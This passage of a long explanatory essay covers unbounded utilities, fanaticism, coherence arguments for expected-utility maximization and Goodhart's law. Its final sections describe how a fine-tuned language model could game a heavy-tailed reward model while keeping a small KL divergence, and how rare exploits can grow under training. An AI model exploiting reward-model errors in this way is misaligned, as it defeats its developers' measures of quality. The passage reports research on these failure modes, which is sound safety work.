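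*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to rank any options, even making breakfast and handing a wallet to a stranger, so the result doesn't mean that it is drawn toward wild gambles.

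He lists several assumptions we could change. His proof assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. He considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption, since people care about their families and not just their perceptions of them. We could also use a utility function that no program can compute, or leave some computable environments out of the prior. He says a bounded utility function "may be" the simplest approach.

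### Contradictions without infinite sums

Perhaps the trouble is only that we are adding up infinite series. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that it goes deeper, because we can derive a contradiction without giving any outcome a number. His argument uses three principles:

- No option is better than itself.
- There is an endless series of prizes A0, A1, A2 and so on, each so much better than the last that a fair coin toss between A0 and the next prize up beats having the current prize for certain.
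- If we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better. Christiano calls this dominance.

Suppose a lottery gives A0 with probability 1/2, A1 with probability 1/4, A2 with probability 1/8, and so on, and we replace each prize with a coin toss between A0 and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new chance of A1 is half of 1/2, the new chance of A2 is half of 1/4, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for A0. These are the same probabilities as before, so the lottery is better than itself.

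The problem gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the prizes have values +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected value begin 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69. If we group these in pairs from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. If we set the first one aside and pair up the rest, every group is positive, so the lottery looks better than nothing. Christiano's proof doesn't depend on these numbers. The contradiction requires only a weaker kind of dominance, under which a mixture of lotteries is worse than a given outcome if every lottery in it is.

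Several readers of Christiano's post objected that both arguments depend on a lottery with infinitely many prizes. Unbounded utilities might be harmless if the biggest prizes are rare enough, and we may not need preferences over every possible infinite lottery. Christiano replied that his actual uncertainty about the world looks like the St. Petersburg game, at least for quantities like the expected number of happy people. De Blanc's theorem supports him for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability. It is less clear that people assign probabilities this way, or that they should.

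Christiano prefers to reject unbounded utilities, though he concedes that it may not be up to us to reject a person's preferences. For anyone who insists on keeping unbounded utilities, he thinks the most appealing option is to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which is a lot to give up.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) reach a similar impasse using only finite prizes in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by just 0.1%, so each one looks worth taking. After 693 trades, the chance of getting anything has dropped to about a half. After 50,000, it is less than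 one in 10^21, and the person will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three properties. A timid theory sometimes refuses a trade like the devil's, however much the prize grows and however little its probability falls. A reckless theory will give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. For someone who maximizes expected utility, recklessness amounts to having a utility function with no upper bound, and timidity to having a bounded one.

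Recklessness conflicts with other principles that are hard to give up. For example, two tickets for separate St. Petersburg games that pay in utility are equally good before either game is played. But the first game's prize is finite however it turns out, so once that game is over, the player would gladly swap the prize for the second ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every transitive reckless theory has this kind of problem, not just expected utility theory. They also show that, given a few weak assumptions, reckless agents become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too, so even the smallest chance of eternal life is better than any finite number of happy years.

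### What the repairs cost

The most popular solution is to bound the utility function. In the devil's trades, suppose the utility of y happy years is y/(y + c), which never reaches 1 and equals one half when y = c. If c is ten billion years, an expected utility maximizer stops after 13 trades, with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years. If c is 10^20 years, it stops after 23 trades, with a 97.7% chance of 10^23 years, so this huge increase in c adds little risk. But if c is 10^50,000 years, the agent accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies. A bounded utility function therefore keeps expected utilities finite but can still lead to extreme behaviour if the bound is too high.

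A low bound has odd effects too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the value of 10^10 years is already close enough to the bound, A is better, and an extra second of misery outweighs an enormous number of happy years at even odds. Distant events can also affect what is worth doing. If the universe already contains nearly as much value as the bound allows, perhaps in remote galaxies long ago, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. A bounded utility function can also favor betting on unlikely possibilities. In a utopia with a happy recorded history, it could be best to help a few people in a way that works only if historians have covered up a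 terrible past, because only then is there much value left to add.

We could instead ignore tiny probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But we can divide any event into many less likely ones. Ten years of happy life can unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below whatever threshold we choose, and ignoring all of them makes no sense. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores the very best and very worst tails of a gamble except to break ties. This version still changes its rankings abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is a trillionth of a percent above it.

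A third repair, called a leverage penalty in discussions of Pascal's mugging, changes the agent's beliefs rather than its values. If somebody says that your choice will affect N people, you could divide the probability of the claim by something like N, on the grounds that very few people can ever have that much power. The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer. But de Blanc's theorem implies that a penalty strong enough to make every expected utility converge must push some probabilities below any floor that a program could calculate. The penalty also makes some claims almost impossible to learn. If the prior for affecting 10^100 people is one in 10^100, the evidence has to favour the claim by 10^100 to one just to bring it to even odds. Christiano also objects that a universe big enough for one decision to affect that many people is big enough for that many people to be making ordinary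 decisions much like ours, so the stakes are enormous even if nobody has special power.

Peters proposes a more radical change, at least for money. Expected value averages over all the ways a gamble could turn out, as if we could pool our winnings with copies of ourselves in parallel worlds. He argues that what matters to a person is how wealth grows over time. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) illustrate this with a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Wealth grows by an expected 5% per round, so a player who starts with $1 and always bets everything has an expected $131.50 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 of each the player has about half a cent. The average is high because a few lucky players become very rich.

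For such gambles, the long-run growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. Peters therefore arrives at Bernoulli's formula and a finite price for the St. Petersburg game without assuming anything about how much people enjoy money. This is an improvement where people reinvest their winnings over many rounds, but it doesn't help much with the harder cases. Because the formula is the same, Menger's prizes make its value infinite again, and Peters and Gell-Mann respond by rejecting Menger's argument that only bounded utility functions are permissible. They also say they did not develop their method for a bet after which the player dies, and the devil's tickets are close to such a bet. The method measures wealth, so it would need a further theory to apply to gambles with other people's lives.

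### Accepting the gamble

Every repair has drawbacks, and some philosophers would rather accept the extreme gambles. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, asks whether to spend $2,000 on preventing a death from malaria or on speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Fanaticism in his sense, which is nearly the same as recklessness, implies that the research is the better choice. Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one in 100 chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million.

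He argues for fanaticism without relying on expected value theory. One of his arguments starts from the idea that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving two million. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some tiny probability, no prize is large enough to beat a guaranteed benefit v. Either a gamble with that probability could beat some smaller guaranteed benefit, or it couldn't beat any. If it could, multiplying the stakes until the smaller benefit is as large as v reverses the ranking. If it couldn't, then somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty, an almost imperceptible drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize.

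Another argument is that our choices today shouldn't depend on how well life went for the ancient Egyptians, since we can't change it. But on a bounded theory that counts all the value in history, they can depend on it. Wilkinson argues that other non-fanatical theories face a version of this problem. Even if known facts about the past make no difference, some kinds of uncertainty about the past can make the risky option better. A person might then prefer the risky option today while knowing that they would switch to the safe one whatever a historian told them about the past.

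Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply that we can resist Wilkinson's case if we take seriously the idea that attitudes to risk vary with the stakes. For example, somebody might give up saving one life for a 90% chance of saving two, but refuse to give up saving a billion for a 90% chance of saving two billion. If that is reasonable, multiplying the stakes can change the right answer, and the scaling argument loses its force. The reply seems harder to defend in the Egyptian case, because if caution depends on how much is at stake overall, we need some reason not to count the lives of people who died long ago.

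The arguments for fanaticism may also prove too much. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) examines the argument from distant events and a related one about what we would prefer if we learned more. He finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, so a fanatic can rely only on restricted versions. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that ruling out fanatical preferences altogether conflicts with three plausible principles. He suggests a middle position for people who dislike fanaticism: they could have incomplete preferences, which leave some sure things and long shots unranked.

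### Which assumption has to go?

The undefined values and the contradictions arise only for lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. With any finite number of prizes, no lottery is better than all its own prizes, and Christiano's swap doesn't reproduce the original lottery. John Q's rule from the previous section was that a result which reverses at infinity signals a badly posed problem. Under that rule, the problem is the infinite lottery, which seems a fair diagnosis of the contradictions.

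An agent can be reckless even when the stakes are finite. The devil needs only 50,000 trades and a finite number of years, so a cutoff removes the problem only if it is low enough to rule out some of his prizes. The agent is willing to make such trades because its values keep rising steeply at finite stakes and it weighs them by probability, so we can't dismiss that willingness as an artefact of the limit.

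When the St. Petersburg game pays in money, we know that the model has left out the limit on the bank's funds. The theorems prove that some set of assumptions can't all be true, but not which one is false. The assumptions also differ in kind. A finite bank is a fact about the world, a bounded utility function is a fact about what the agent wants, and a leverage penalty is a fact about what it believes. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that physics allows only finitely many possible outcomes, because information has a maximum density and we can affect only a finite region. If that is true, every utility function over the possible outcomes is bounded. But an agent that gives any probability to different physics still has to decide what to do about the outcomes that its best theory rules out, so a fact about the world may not be enough to solve the problem.

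### What would an actual agent do?

These results alone are not enough to predict how an agent will behave. An agent whose expected utilities are all undefined still acts, and its actions depend on how it approximates the calculation. Suppose a program estimates the value of the St. Petersburg game by averaging simulated games. It will typically get roughly $12 from a thousand games and $22 from a million, although the true expected value is infinite. People do something similar when they consider only a few possible outcomes. Such an agent has a cutoff, even if nobody chose it deliberately, and that cutoff can determine whether it pays the mugger.

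An agent that takes enormous stakes seriously might still refuse to hand over its wallet, because if astronomically good outcomes are possible, there are probably better ways to pursue them than trusting a stranger. Christiano suggests that when utilities are very large but bounded, a reasonable strategy is to keep options open, work out what is going on and "stay sane". That looks much more like ordinary prudence than like Pascal's mugging, at least until someone makes an offer backed by better evidence.

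Even if one gamble is better than another, it doesn't follow that somebody should take it. Beckstead and Thomas rank gambles by value, but don't claim that we should always choose the best one. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases, but suggests that even if fanaticism is true, we may often be justified in our reluctance to accept fanatical conclusions. It is even less clear that an artificial agent would take the better gamble, because nobody has yet shown that it would have a fixed utility function or choose by expected utility.

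## Must capable agents come close to ideal expected-utility maximizers?

The best-known argument that capable agents must come close to maximizing expected utility is that agents that don't will, in some situations, throw away things they value. Developers want their systems to stop wasting things, and a capable system might correct itself, so the inconsistencies that cause the waste should gradually disappear. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky (2017) developed it at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. AI safety researchers call it the coherence argument.

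### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The seller offers pineapple instead, for one cent. The customer prefers pineapple to mushroom, and pays.
2. The seller offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free. The customer prefers onion, and accepts.
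3. The seller offers to replace the onion with mushroom for free. The customer prefers mushroom, and accepts.

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less. If each preference is worth a cent to the customer, the seller can charge for all three swaps, and a thousand rounds cost $30. Philosophers call this a money pump, and any consistent ranking of the three toppings would stop it. No utility function fits the customer's preferences, because it would have to score onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion.

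Inconsistent attitudes to risk can cost money too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first with every chance of winning cut in half, so an expected utility maximizer would rank both pairs the same way. In Yudkowsky's money pump, a coin toss determines whether the player gets to play, and a switch sets which prize they play for. The switch starts at the $1 million setting. Before the toss, the player pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, the old setting would now guarantee $1 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. The player ends up one or two cents poorer than if they had left the switch alone.

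This pump works only on players who don't foresee the second offer. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since built pumps against agents that know every offer in advance.

An agent can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives. An administrator who pays for the transplant but refuses the training could have saved a hundred times as many people with a hundredth of the money. To avoid such mistakes, the administrator must act as if a life had a single price, perhaps $500,000, and accept every affordable option that costs less per life. The administrator doesn't have to think of a price, or even approve of the idea. This is probably the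 strongest version of the argument, because money is always limited but skilled exploiters may be rare.

### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern linked consistency to expected utility by proving that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation, as Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, so the coherence argument needs a separate reason to expect each condition to hold.

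| Condition | What it requires | Can breaking it lead to a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Yes, but a simple policy prevents it |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes for circular preferences; the general case relies on completeness |
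| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C | Yes, but the argument relies on completeness |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | Nobody has shown that it can |

Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent always ends up choosing something. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two $10 pots would make you prefer that pot. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences.

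Such a gap can cost you money. You might turn down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. You would have lost a dollar without acting against any preference. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. This policy blocks every money pump of this type. It also never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. A competent agent could therefore keep its gaps indefinitely.

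Shah, an AI researcher, replied under Thornley's post with a proof that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof, but having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility, and an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. They eventually agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed, mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving completeness out of their summaries.

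Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict behaviour. This is plausible, because someone who turns down the egg and then keeps the album acts just like someone who slightly preferred the album all along.

Bales finds a clearer gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an AI regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, a 0.001% risk, or any smaller one. This is odd, but the AI gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Swindlers can't easily exploit it either, because, as with Pascal's mugger, it can probably find a better use for its money.

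### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if an AI meets all four conditions, we know nothing about what it will do. A robot that twitches on the floor perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to a history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Even a victim of a money pump can be described as a maximizer. Bales describes an agent that pays three cents to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2, and an apple at time 3, and considered three cents a fair price.

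This is logically correct, but a utility function written after the fact doesn't help us predict anything, because we would need a full list of the robot's twitches before we could write the function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic and argues that if modelling a system as a maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it.

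We can also restrict what the agent cares about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting in which only the state of the world at some final time has value. An agent in this setting can't value a series of trades that returns it to where it started for its own sake, so paying for one is a mistake if the agent would rather end up with more money. Training may impose a similar restriction in practice. If developers score a system on its results, they select against paying for circular trades.

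Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a different reply, which is that a system with internal conflicts can have a reason to resolve them. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to resolve their conflict eventually and drive off. Her AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, for a membership whose morning classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, but if the assistant actually cares about the user's money and fitness,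 it has a reason to change.

Grace sees three pressures on such a system: it may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more consistent competitors may beat it. She expects most corrections to be small. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

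These replies restore some content to the coherence argument, but each adds a premise about what the agent wants or how people trained it. Those premises are plausible for many systems, but they don't follow from the theorem.

### Is full consistency worth the cost?

Companies face fierce competition, and yet many boards take decisions in a way that allows circular preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol rank three plans as follows:

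- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales infers that such inconsistency does little harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

An exploiter can run a money pump only if they know the victim's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Lying to the victim or trading on better information is easier, and both also work on perfectly consistent agents. Developers who want to protect an AI from losing money might therefore do better to teach it more about finance than to remove its last circular preference.

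A system that builds its own successor may even have a reason to keep cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then spend resources to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as making things worse.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so no physical agent can achieve it in general. A table with a separate entry for every combination of just 300 yes-or-no facts would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, but it then misses details that may matter.

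Yudkowsky agrees that perfect consistency usually takes too many resources, but argues that if a powerful machine can't detect its own circular behaviour, people probably won't either, so the machine will still look consistent to us. That seems reasonable for a system that is better than people at everything, but less convincing for one that is very good at some tasks and bad at others. Even when we can't find any inconsistencies, we may not know which utility function would describe the system.

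### From thermostats to mining empires

Since exact maximizers can't exist, Grace describes a spectrum of what she calls pseudo-agents, which push toward a goal without being utility maximizers. A thermostat is near one end, and one that also controls the windows is a little further along. Near the other end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep a room at 68°F (20°C), by upgrading the house, buying research and building a vast mining empire. Humans are somewhere in between. Grace adds that a single spectrum may be misleading, because how consistently a system evaluates its options could be largely separate from how much it tends to modify itself.

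Some useful systems might have no tendency to move along the spectrum. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so. Unless a rule led it to examine its own rules, nothing inside it would make it more consistent.

Goal-directed systems are economically valuable because they can take over high-level planning from their users. But if a strong maximizer does a lot of damage when its goal is slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose a less goal-directed system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but she sees no reason to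 expect a very high degree of it.

### What would make a maximizer dangerous?

The frightening agent in most limit arguments has several properties besides consistency. It cares about the distant future, always has a use for more resources, and accepts any means to its end. The four conditions don't require any of these properties. They allow a utility function to be bounded or unbounded, and to depend on how the agent acts as well as on what happens.

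Chess programs far surpass human players while considering only legal moves, and they don't try to hack their opponents. We can also imagine a trading system whose utility function gives 1 for copying a ruthless profit maximizer's trade when that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade when it isn't, and 0 for anything else. This system maximizes expected utility perfectly and gives up only the illegal profits, although it obeys the law only as well as it understands it. By contrast, Bales mentions a utility function that gives one unit for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with that goal would nearly always benefit from more time and more computers.

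A bounded utility function prevents the infinities of the previous section, but it doesn't stop an agent from using more and more resources. Suppose an AI cares only about whether one particular house is still standing in a hundred years. Its utility can never exceed 1, yet it could keep hiring guards to raise the probability that the house survives from 99.9% to 99.99%. The chess program is harmless because it considers such a narrow set of actions, not because its utility is bounded.

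The dangerous properties might still emerge for practical reasons. It is easier to score a system on its results than on its conduct. A trading firm knows its profits every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. People also want agents for long tasks where they know the result they want but not how to get it. But developers who want to keep their customers have good reason to build in constraints. Settling this question requires evidence about training, markets and oversight, which money-pump arguments don't provide.

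### How strong is the pull toward consistency?

Bales ends up with the weaker claim that optimization tends to push AI systems toward behaving like consistent maximizers, especially in situations they often encounter and where inconsistency leads to much worse results. This seems right. If the pressure comes from training, we should expect the most consistency in situations that resemble their training.

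Nobody knows how strongly agents are pushed toward consistent choices. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped humans from making the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million, though engineers can change a machine much faster than evolution changes a species. More intelligence may not make an agent more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory, perhaps because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict.

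Self-correction can also go wrong. In one of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to match pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas and bananas to oranges, values oranges and pears equally, and still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but doesn't know.

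How consistent an agent becomes depends as much on the range of choices it faces as on the strength of the pressure to be consistent. A trading AI that priced the same risk differently in two parts of its portfolio would lose money every day, and its developers would notice. We can reasonably expect such a system to become quite consistent about risk and return. But the same pressure gives it little reason to form a view on how many dollars of profit are worth a change in the world a thousand years from now, because it never has to make that trade.

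## Does a flawed measure fail without bound as optimization increases?

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still maximize the wrong thing. The simplest model of this treats a measure M as the true goal G plus an error E:

M = G + E.

Suppose an employer hires people on a test score that reflects both ability, G, and luck on the day, E. Both average zero, and they are independent, so lucky applicants are no more or less able than the rest. The employer optimizes by raising the minimum score. Whether the ability of those hired keeps improving depends on how common large values of E are.

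If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the average ability of applicants who score m is

m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, include a proof. With equal variances the answer is m/2, so an applicant who scores 10 has an average ability of 5. The gap between score and ability grows forever, but a higher score always means a better applicant.

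Now suppose that luck follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common. Such values might arise if a clerk occasionally types an extra zero. The table gives the average ability at each score when ability has a variance of 1 and luck follows either a bell curve with the same variance or a standard Cauchy distribution.

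| Score m | Average ability, bell-curve error | Average ability, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, applicants' average ability peaks at a score of about 2.5 and then falls toward zero, roughly as 2/m for a high score m. Zero is the average ability of all applicants, so an extremely selective employer does barely better than one who hires at random.

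The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. When ability and luck both follow bell curves, a score of 10 made of 5 points of each is about 70 billion times as likely as one made of luck alone. When luck follows the Cauchy distribution instead, pure luck is about 70,000 times as likely as the even split. About 3% of applicants then score above 10, compared with about one in a trillion when both parts follow bell curves.

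### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal.

- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for noise, as in the hiring example.
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and then just longer.
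- **Causal:** somebody intervenes on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals breaks the link, like an applicant who buys the answers to the test.

Only extremal failure depends on extremes by definition. Regressional failure begins with even slight selection, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest to overcome, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. This correction requires knowing the distribution of the errors. With Cauchy errors, it means preferring an applicant who scored 2.5 to one who scored 100. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because a system can behave well throughout the tested range and then change sharply outside it.

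### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers of language models often use a reward model as their measure. This is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. To limit the damage from its errors, they usually add the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

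D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives response x, and P(x) is the new model's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the new model always gives a response that used to appear once in 1,000 times, the divergence is 6.9 nats. If it gives that response 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.014.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the small penalty for occasional behaviour can make the KL penalty ineffective. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches that average within the limit. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new model could raise the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds about 15 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.15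 nats. It could instead raise the chance of rewards above a million to 0.001%, which also adds about 15 but gives a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the same two changes would each add about 10 and give a KL divergence of about 10 nats, so aiming for rarer rewards would not reduce the divergence.

The new model acts like the old one nearly all the time, so if the heavy tail comes from errors and the true goal has a light tail, the average goal value stays close to where it started. "Catastrophic" here means only this lack of improvement. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same idea, takes the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a second task gets no worse than random at the first. The post adds that its assumptions, which include independent errors, don't imply unlimited harm.

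Kwa and colleagues also prove an optimistic result. If the goal has no upper limit and the errors are independent and light-tailed, the expected goal grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. They prove similar optimistic and pessimistic results without the penalty, for an agent that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold. The optimistic result then requires the error's tail to be thinner than exponential. The pessimistic result requires the error's tail to be heavy in a slightly stronger sense than before, and the goal's tail to be much thinner than the error's.

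*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in rare responses more heavily. In the example with probability 1/t³, the order-2 version gives a penalty of 11.5 for the boost above 1,000 and 18.4 for the boost above a million, so the penalty grows as the boosted rewards get rarer. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, though not power laws like this one. So part of the problem is specific to KL. But limiting how far the measured reward can rise doesn't guarantee that the goal will improve.

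These theorems show which models exist, but not which ones training will find. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would raise both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve performance on the goal. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a model trained this way may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other responses get worse.

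### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The distributions of scores mostly looked like bell curves. The larger model's distribution on random strings was ambiguous, but language models don't produce random strings.

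Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making the model write it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02, whereas the exploit in the theorem raises the reward a lot with little divergence.

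This is decent evidence that those two models had light tails in the strings searched. But those were a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Newer reward models could also differ. A developer can rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward, but if the goal itself has a heavy tail, the cap erases differences that matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

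### From useless to harmful

Many people worry that optimization will go beyond a return to the average and leave things worse than if nobody had optimized. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They identify the form by the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options, which falls to about zero in the weak form and becomes negative in the strong form.

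The weak form appears when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent and exponentially distributed. Beyond a score of 1, any further increase comes from error alone, so the goal levels off. If the errors are small, it levels off near the top, at about 0.99 for an average error of 0.01. If the errors follow a power law, the goal rises and then falls back to the average of all options. Optimization is harmful during the fall because it loses earlier gains, but the goal ends no lower than it began.

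A high correlation gives little protection against power-law errors. By one rough estimate, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe only for picking the top 14% of options, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a thicker power-law tail than the error, meaning that excellent outcomes are more common than huge mistakes, the measure becomes almost perfect at the top.

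To get below the starting average, we have to drop independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do this for two cases. In the first, the goal and error follow bell curves and may be correlated. The goal still rises without bound as long as it varies more than the error does. They call this "benign", because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure among top options goes to zero. (With larger errors that pull strongly against the goal, it could fall, but then the measure would have been negatively correlated with the goal from the start.)

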